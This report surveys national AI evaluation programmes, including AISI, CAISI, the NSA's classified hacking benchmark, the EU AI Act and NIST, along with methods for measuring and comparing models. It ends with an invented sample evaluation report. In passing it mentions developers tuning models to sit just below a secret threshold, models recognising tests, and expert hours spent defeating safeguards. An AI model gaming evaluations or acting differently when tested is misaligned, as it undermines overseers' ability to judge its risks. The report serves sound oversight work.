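Suppose an agent reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads two million stored ones and writes 50,000. The job would cost about $0.38 with DeepSeek and $0.45 with GPT-5.4 mini. If the agent reads a million new tokens, rereads none and writes the same amount, the job would cost about $1.91 with DeepSeek and $0.98 with GPT-5.4 mini. The models will also use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so buyers need to compare the cost of a whole task.

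CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. This avoids penalising a model that costs more because it solves harder tasks, but it leaves out the money users waste on failures. The result also depends on the reference model. In an earlier evaluation by NIST, an American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model of the time. The apparent reversal could come from better value at DeepSeek, a different American rival or different benchmarks.

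### A joint assessment in one week

On 23 July 2026, the British and American institutes published results for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the strongest American models.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM's score was a few points higher than in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, which may reflect a change in the set-up. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models did so in an average of 20.

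Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. This is good evidence that it can attack a small, weakly defended network if someone first gives it access. But ten attempts give a poor estimate of how often it would succeed, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 45%.

Speed limited what the institutes could measure. They ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of the way Moonshot AI hosted it. The model's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than other models' scores. An early result can still be useful despite this uncertainty, because Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights within days and would not be able to recall them.

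A national programme can test a model quickly but be slow to publish the results. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a former US State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them.

### Executive Order 14409

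President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

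The order also called for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as a covered model. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help the government choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

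*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials completed the testing framework by its August deadline. Later that month, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the programme, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what share of frontier models it covers.

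Cooperation is voluntary in that the order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model and expressly rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that companies still cannot opt out of NSA oversight, because the order requires the agency to build its benchmark whether or not they cooperate. A company that declines could also face pressure by other means. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

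The same analysis identifies gaps in the framework. A major developer might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find a problem. AISI's experience with token budgets makes the last concern plausible, since a hurried test can badly underestimate a model's abilities. The order also covers only hacking, so a model could fall below its threshold and still be dangerous in biology.

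### Secrecy and the right to check

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and authority to catch a mistake. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

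Mistakes are most likely near the threshold. Suppose the NSA counted a model as covered if it solved at least 50 of 100 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 45% would reach that mark by luck about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 55% would miss it about 13% of the time. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a developer that received only the verdict could not tell whether its model was borderline.

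There are good reasons to keep the tasks and the threshold secret. Published tasks could end up in models' training data. Realistic hacking tasks might also reveal unfixed security flaws or the government's own methods. If the threshold were public, a developer could tune a model to score just below it without making it less dangerous.

These reasons justify limiting who sees the benchmark, but they do not justify letting a single agency write and apply it without review. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and staff who do classified work, so they could check the tasks and scoring without making them public. The government would still make the final decision.

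This would be an improvement, though the centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government, because the Defense Department would choose them and the NSA is part of that department. An extra review would also take time, and the window is only 30 days. The assessors could reduce the delay by checking the benchmark before any model arrives and then reviewing only borderline or surprising results.

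The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The case for secrecy is weaker here, because a rule about who may receive a model early does not reveal how to attack anything. Publishing the criteria would also help reassure companies that the government was not favouring their competitors.

An agency can publish its conclusions while protecting its methods. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography that protects much of the internet, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA could also announce that it had tested a model, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on, without releasing the test tasks.

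The present arrangement may change, because in October the White House gave a new Super Intelligence Force 120 days to recommend policies on matters including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches. The same month, CAISSI, the NSA and a third agency defined a "control incident" in terms of significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this definition would exclude harm caused by a hijacked agent. A low incident count would therefore not show that agents were safe from attackers.

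### NIST's held-out data

NIST is also building a less secretive kind of held-out test. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST describes a "sequestered testbed" for researchers, meaning that they cannot access the test data.

Such a service could fill a gap between public benchmarks and classified ones. Small developers and universities could get an independent score on data their models have not seen, without building a test themselves. Several organisations could also use the same data, which would make their results easier to compare.

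Developers can still overfit to a test when its data is secret. A developer who submits 20 versions of a model and reports the best score benefits from luck, as does a tester who tries 20 prompts. NIST could limit submissions and replace some items regularly. It would also need to pay for careful checking, since FrontierMath showed that a private test can still contain many errors.

### The European Union and Asia

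Of these programmes, the European Commission's has the strongest formal powers. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

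A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. By comparison, AISI and CAISI depend on developers' cooperation for early access to closed models, and neither can stop a release.

The EU is also more open than the US about how it decides which models need the closest attention. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American threshold with the AI Act's public criteria. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, which a developer can work out before any testing. But training computation is only a rough guide to danger, because it does not measure hacking ability, and better tools can make a model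 more capable without further training.

Singapore, Japan and South Korea have added measures of how models behave in different languages. In a joint exercise led by Singapore, members of the International Network tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean and Malay. The tests covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks, and both people and language models graded the answers. Human grading is especially important in multilingual tests because a language model that grades well in English may miss a harmful answer in Malay.

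## Proposed standard measures for a national programme

National programmes report results in ways that are hard to compare. AISI gives the hours its experts need to defeat a safeguard, CAISI gives a model's lag in months, and the NSA's benchmark is classified. A government needs to choose a few measures and keep their definitions stable if it wants to compare models from one year to the next.

### Eight candidate measures

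Evaluators already use or have proposed all the measures in this table.

| Measure | Unit and calculation | Decision it serves | Main weakness | Who uses or proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out domain score | Percentage of unseen items solved, with a 95% interval | Whether a model is better than its rivals in one field | Outsiders cannot easily find faulty items | CAISI |
| Score against computing budget | Percentage solved at each token budget, drawn as a curve | Whether a low score would rise with more spending | A better scaffold can raise the whole curve | AISI |
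| Time horizon | Hours of skilled human work at which the fitted success rate is 50% or 80% | How soon to prepare for agents that do longer work alone | Too few long tasks | METR (both rates), AISI (80%) |
| Success on repeated attempts | Percentage of tasks on which all *k* attempts succeed, or at least one does | Whether an agent can work unchecked, or an attacker can succeed by retrying | Counts trivial and disastrous failures alike | Princeton University (repeated runs) |
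| Uplift | Success rate with the model, minus or divided by the rate with a stated alternative | Whether the model adds to what people can already do | Slow, and depends on the participants' skill | AISI, Hong and colleagues |
| Rate of a specified unwanted behaviour | Runs that contain it, divided by all runs, with an upper limit | Whether to let an agent act without supervision | The model may recognise the test | AISI |
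| Effort to defeat safeguards | Expert hours until an attack works | Whether safeguards are ready for release | A published attack can cut the time to minutes | AISI |
| Combined index | Points on a scale fitted to many tests | Whether progress is speeding up, and how far one model trails another | Hides specialised abilities | CAISI, Epoch AI |

The comparison in an uplift study should match the decision the study will inform. AISI and Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet alone, which shows what AI adds to older tools. For a decision about releasing a new model, a comparison with the best model already available would be more useful, because withholding the new model would achieve little if it offers no uplift beyond the available one.

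A set of questions cannot replace a trial with people. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Its makers wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly, but this domain score does not measure what novices gain.

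Testers can also measure the effort needed to defeat safeguards by asking the attackers. In a pilot study, NIST (2025) had people try to break the rules of three kinds of chatbot, for example by getting one to reveal the plot of a television series, a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information. Participants reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, and rated their effort from 1 to 5. The ratings are easy to collect, but one person's "high effort" may be another's "average", so hours are easier to compare. NIST also counted it as a violation when a chatbot withheld permitted information, so a chatbot could not get a perfect result by refusing everything.

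### Keeping scores comparable when tests change

Testers have to replace test items as models master them or the answers leak. To keep results comparable over time, they then need to convert scores on the new version to the old scale.

In item response theory, each version of a test has its own arbitrary zero, but items that appear in both versions can link them. Suppose 20 shared items have an average difficulty of 0.3 on the old scale and −0.4 on the new one. The items are the same, so the difference of 0.7 comes from the position of the zero, and the tester adds it to every new ability:

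ability on old scale = ability on new scale + 0.3 − (−0.4) = ability on new scale + 0.7

A model with an ability of 1.5 on the new version therefore has an ability of 2.2 on the old scale. The tester can compare it with a model that took only the old version, if four assumptions hold:

- The shared items are as hard for new models as for old models of the same ability.
- Both versions measure the same construct.
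- One unit means the same amount of ability on both scales.
- Testers used the same scaffold, token budget and scoring rule for both versions.

If the units differ, the conversion needs a multiplier as well as a constant. Suppose the difficulties of the shared items have a standard deviation of 1.2 on the old scale and 1.0 on the new one. Each new unit then equals 1.2 old units, and the model's ability on the old scale is 0.3 + 1.2 × (1.5 + 0.4), or about 2.6.

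The link also has a margin of error, because some items will shift by more than 0.7 and others by less. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the link is 0.6/√20, or about 0.13. A programme that replaced its test ten times, with an equally precise link each time, would accumulate a standard error of about 0.42. Testers can limit this build-up by linking some new versions directly to a much older one.

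Leaked items cause a larger problem, and the shared items are the most likely to leak because they have been in use the longest. If they have leaked to all the new models, they look easier than the new items, and their average difficulty on the new scale falls from −0.4 to −0.9. The tester then adds 1.2 instead of 0.7, which overstates every new model's ability by 0.5. On CAISI's scale, this error would equal about 91 points, or more than a month and a half of progress at the recent pace of the American frontier.

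If only a few shared items leaked, the tester can look for items that have become unusually easy for new models. Psychometricians call this a test of differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains that the standard test compares two groups at the same level of ability. But if most of the shared items leaked, the tester has no sound way to match the groups by ability.

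Models can provide a second link. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that, in educational testing, two tests can be linked by shared items or shared test-takers. Having every student answer every question is rarely practical, but a language model can answer them all. A programme could keep copies of several open-weight models and run them on each new version of the test. A model trained before the leak cannot have learned the leaked answers, so a disagreement between the two links would be a warning of a leak. The stored models will eventually be too weak to solve the new items, so the programme would need to add newer models regularly.

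### Where existing series break

Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence for such forecasts. Costa collected public records on 62 AI models up to 12 August 2026 and found several places where the data do not support a continuous trend.

One break came in January 2026, when METR changed its task suite, which widened the measured differences between models. Costa estimates the widening at about 21% (95% interval 2% to 39%), based on seven models tested on both suites. This alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to about 137, so much of the fall to 131 days that METR reported may have come from the new suite rather than from faster progress.

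The choice of score scale may also affect whether two tests can be linked. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gap between a model's scores on the two tests was roughly constant in log-odds, but in percentages the differences between models were about 31% larger on MMLU-Pro. The tests also demand different amounts of reasoning, so they may not measure the same thing.

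Six or seven shared models are too few to settle such questions. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take 23 to 31 shared models, if the models were as varied and the results as noisy as in these comparisons. A programme should therefore choose its shared models before it retires the old test, and they should come from different developers and cover the full range of scores.

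Other series have too few models in common. Only seven of the 62 models had both a METR time horizon and a public estimate of training computation, and none of the 35 open-weight models had a METR time horizon. These data therefore did not allow a comparison of Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones by time horizon.

The evidence also depends heavily on METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 main quantitative results (73%), so an error in its method could affect most of them at once. This percentage describes Costa's sample, which was chosen partly to compare time horizons with computation, and is weak evidence about AI evaluation as a whole. The breaks in the series are better established because they do not depend on how many other results the sample includes.

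### One index or a profile

An index that combines tests can keep measuring progress after individual tests saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, although its method used no information about dates. It argues that an index could reveal a sudden acceleration, such as one that AI systems might cause by automating AI research. An index also makes it harder to pick a flattering test.

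Conclusions drawn from one index can remain the same when another is used. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI, measured gaps between models on Epoch's index. It then repeated the analysis with an index from Artificial Analysis, which covered 55% of the papers, and the results for its first two hypotheses were in the same direction.

A profile, which gives a separate result for each property, is useful because most decisions concern one kind of ability. If an index averages five domains equally, a 20-point rise in hacking raises it by only four points, and a security agency needs to see the full rise. Costa reviewed 56 further sources on measurement, grouped them into 16 approaches, and concluded that no approach could replace the others with a single number.

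Another way to combine results is to use the worst score, as NIST's pilot appears to have done. It scored chatbots from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk, in three kinds of test: fixed prompts, deliberate attacks and ordinary use. In all three published examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three test scores. A meal-planning chatbot scored 6.3, 3.4 and 2.8, so its overall score was 6.3 rather than the average of 4.2. This rule keeps a good result from hiding a bad one, but a single faulty test can determine the overall score.

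A programme could publish a profile for decisions and an index for the long-term trend, much as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Secret or public items

Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which made DualChem with CAISI, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. Scale has an interest in this argument because it makes such tests, but CAISI's results on the held-out PortBench support it.

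The best argument for making test items public is that outsiders can find mistakes in them, which they could not do with FrontierMath. Public items also let a developer check a result it disputes.

A programme can publish its testing method while keeping the test items secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the US government had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August, so outsiders could not judge even the procedure. The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside assessors, who would help with this problem.

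Testers can also share different information with different people. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposes three levels for biology tests: public, trusted experts only, and private. Restricting access is sensible for details that could help someone make a weapon. But a developer might also want to keep an embarrassing result private, so someone outside the company should review what goes in each level.

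These cases suggest a compromise, though this is an inference, not a published proposal. A programme could keep items secret while they are in use, pay outsiders to check them, and publish the harmless ones after retiring them. Items shared between versions would have to stay secret until they were no longer needed to link those versions.

### Typical or best performance

Buyers need to know how a model typically performs in the set-up they will use, while people who assess danger need to know the best it can do. A programme that serves both should report both results, with the settings and effort used to get each.

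Neither result describes rare disasters. Princeton University recommends that testers also report the worst outcomes and how serious the failures were. Suppose one agent fails on 5% of tasks by leaving a form incomplete, while another fails on 1% by deleting a database. The second has the better average, but few organisations would want to use it. Worst-case figures tend to get worse with more runs, so testers should compare models over the same number of runs.

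### Fixed thresholds or comparison with people

A fixed threshold commits a government to act on a result that it might later prefer to explain away. Princeton University gives the example of aircraft systems, which must meet reliability targets before they enter service. The targets depend on how serious a failure would be. A government could similarly decide that a model needs stronger safeguards if it completes a certain simulated attack in at least two of ten attempts.

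Choosing the number is difficult. Comparison with people gives a score practical meaning. AISI's biology scores, for example, are informative mainly because PhD-level experts answered the same questions. But human results depend on the test conditions, and those experts might have scored higher with another hour or better reference material. Costa notes that testers need to define which people they are comparing with the model, and give both matching tools and time.

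Human performance also changes as people start using AI, so a threshold of "better than an expert" would move over time. It therefore seems reasonable to use human results to choose a threshold and then fix it as a number. The government can revise the number later, but it should say when and why it does so.

### Choosing tests on a limited budget

A programme cannot run every measure on every model. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply a principle of EU law to this problem. Several of them work for the European Commission, but they write in a personal capacity. They ask three things of a test that a regulator wants to require:

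- It should be suitable, which means realistic, able to detect changes in performance, closely tied to the risk, and scientifically rigorous.
- It should be necessary, meaning that no cheaper or less intrusive test is at least as informative.
- It should be balanced, so that the burden does not clearly outweigh what the test reveals about the risk.

Like France's evaluation institute, they recommend starting with cheap tests and going further only if the results are unclear or suggest danger. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to find unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three possible tests, shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench covers more stages of an attack under more realistic conditions,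 but is harder to set up. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws, and appears to cost the most.

This example also answers the objection that light tests can miss dangerous abilities. HonestCyberEval is cheap because it gives the model extra help, so failure is useful evidence that the model lacks the ability. Saving money by cutting the token budget makes the task harder, so failure is much weaker evidence.

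Screening models first could save a lot of money. Suppose a programme has 20 models to assess each year, and screening costs $10,000 per model and a full evaluation costs $150,000. Fully evaluating every model would cost $3 million. Screening all 20 and fully evaluating the five most worrying would cost $950,000.

Mougan and colleagues call how to weigh information against burden an open research problem, and they offer no formula for it. Their framework is useful for explaining a choice between tests, but two reasonable regulators could apply it to the same three tests and choose differently.

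### Measuring the programme itself

A national programme can also publish measures of its own work. The table gives four and distinguishes published proposals from inferences.

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Major releases tested, divided by all major releases | Depends on the definition of "major" | Inference from the gaps in voluntary schemes |
| Time to report | Share of evaluations published within 60 days of starting | Can encourage hurried tests | Inference from the delay in publishing DeepSeek-R1 results |
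| Agreement between teams | Difference between two teams' scores, divided by its standard error | Both teams may use the same faulty items | Costa proposes replication by several laboratories |
| Success in prediction | Average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes | Serious outcomes are rare | Costa proposes checking forecasts against later results |

Coverage of major releases is more informative than a count of evaluations. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports "more than 40" evaluations for CAISI, but that many could include every important model or miss the most dangerous one. A programme should define a major release in advance so that it can't leave out awkward cases. For example, it could count any model within a set distance of the highest score on a combined index. It should also report pre-release and post-release tests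 separately.

An average publication time leaves out reports that are never published. If a programme publishes six evaluations after 30 days each and shelves four, its average is 30 days, even though it has published only 60% of its evaluations. This matters because political leaders can block publication. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments in June 2026. CAISI published reports on two Chinese models in July, so the restriction was either brief or selective.

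Transformer compares the British and American institutes (AISI and CAISI) partly by the vulnerabilities that developers credit them with finding. The documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several from AISI and none from CAISI. AISI also has almost six times CAISI's funding. Counting credited vulnerabilities is easy, but the count misses anything an institute reports privately, and it falls when developers build better safeguards.

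To measure agreement, two teams would test the same model without seeing each other's results. Suppose one gets 52% and the other 58%, each with a standard error of three points. The six-point difference has a standard error of 4.2, so chance could easily explain it. A difference of 15 points would suggest that the teams had used different methods or that one had made a mistake. Each team should also use some items of its own, because errors in a shared answer key could skew both results without making them differ.

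Predicting what will happen after a system's release is the hardest and most important test for a programme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. A programme can measure its own gap by recording forecasts and comparing them with what happens. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that someone will publish a way around a model's safeguards within three months. The squared error is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if this happens and 0.49 if it does not. Always forecasting 50% would give an average error of 0.25, so a programme's evaluations should help it achieve a lower average than that.

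The programme should interpret its forecasting record with care, because a developer that strengthens its safeguards after a bad result can prevent the predicted outcome and make a good forecast look wrong. It should record what the developer changed and make a new forecast for the revised model.

### A sample report on an invented model

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), says that a report should state the purpose, methods, configuration and uncertainty of an evaluation, and withhold details that could enable misuse. The following report applies this advice to Heron 2. The model and all the figures are invented.

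*Purpose:* to decide whether Heron 2 needs stronger protection against criminal hacking before release.

Testing took three weeks and used the final version. Safeguards were off except in the safeguard and customer service tests. The main hacking score used a budget of 10 million tokens and settings chosen using separate items.

| Measure | Invented result | Readers may conclude | Readers may not conclude |
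|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out hacking score | 46% of 120 tasks (95% interval 38–54%) | Heron 2 can solve about half of tasks like these | It can break into a well-defended company |
| Score against budget | 28% at 1 million tokens, 46% at 10 million, 57% at 50 million | A richer attacker would probably do better | 57% is its limit |
| Software time horizon | 6 hours at 50% (interval 3–13 hours); 50 minutes at 80% (interval 25–100 minutes) | It succeeds about half the time on self-contained six-hour tasks | It can replace an employee for six hours |
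| Repeated customer-service attempts | 82% succeed on average; all five succeed on 58% of tasks | Its work needs checking | It fails harmlessly |
| Uplift | Not measured | Nothing about what novices gain | Novices gain nothing |
| Attacks outside the permitted scope | None in 300 separate scenarios; it mentioned a test in 40% | The rate in scenarios like these is probably below 1% | The rate in ordinary use is below 1% |
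| Effort to defeat safeguards | Three expert teams took 6, 11 and 19 hours | Skilled attackers can defeat the current safeguards | Every attacker will need at least 6 hours |
| Combined index | 1,120 ± 30 | Overall ability is close to that of the best model four months ago | It is no more dangerous than that model |

Together, the hacking and safeguard results justify stronger safeguards before release, but they do not show how much damage the model would cause without those safeguards.

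*Withheld:* the hacking tasks and the methods that defeated the safeguards. The developer and two outside reviewers have received both.

*Next test:* after the developer changes the safeguards, or within six months of release if someone publishes a better scaffold.
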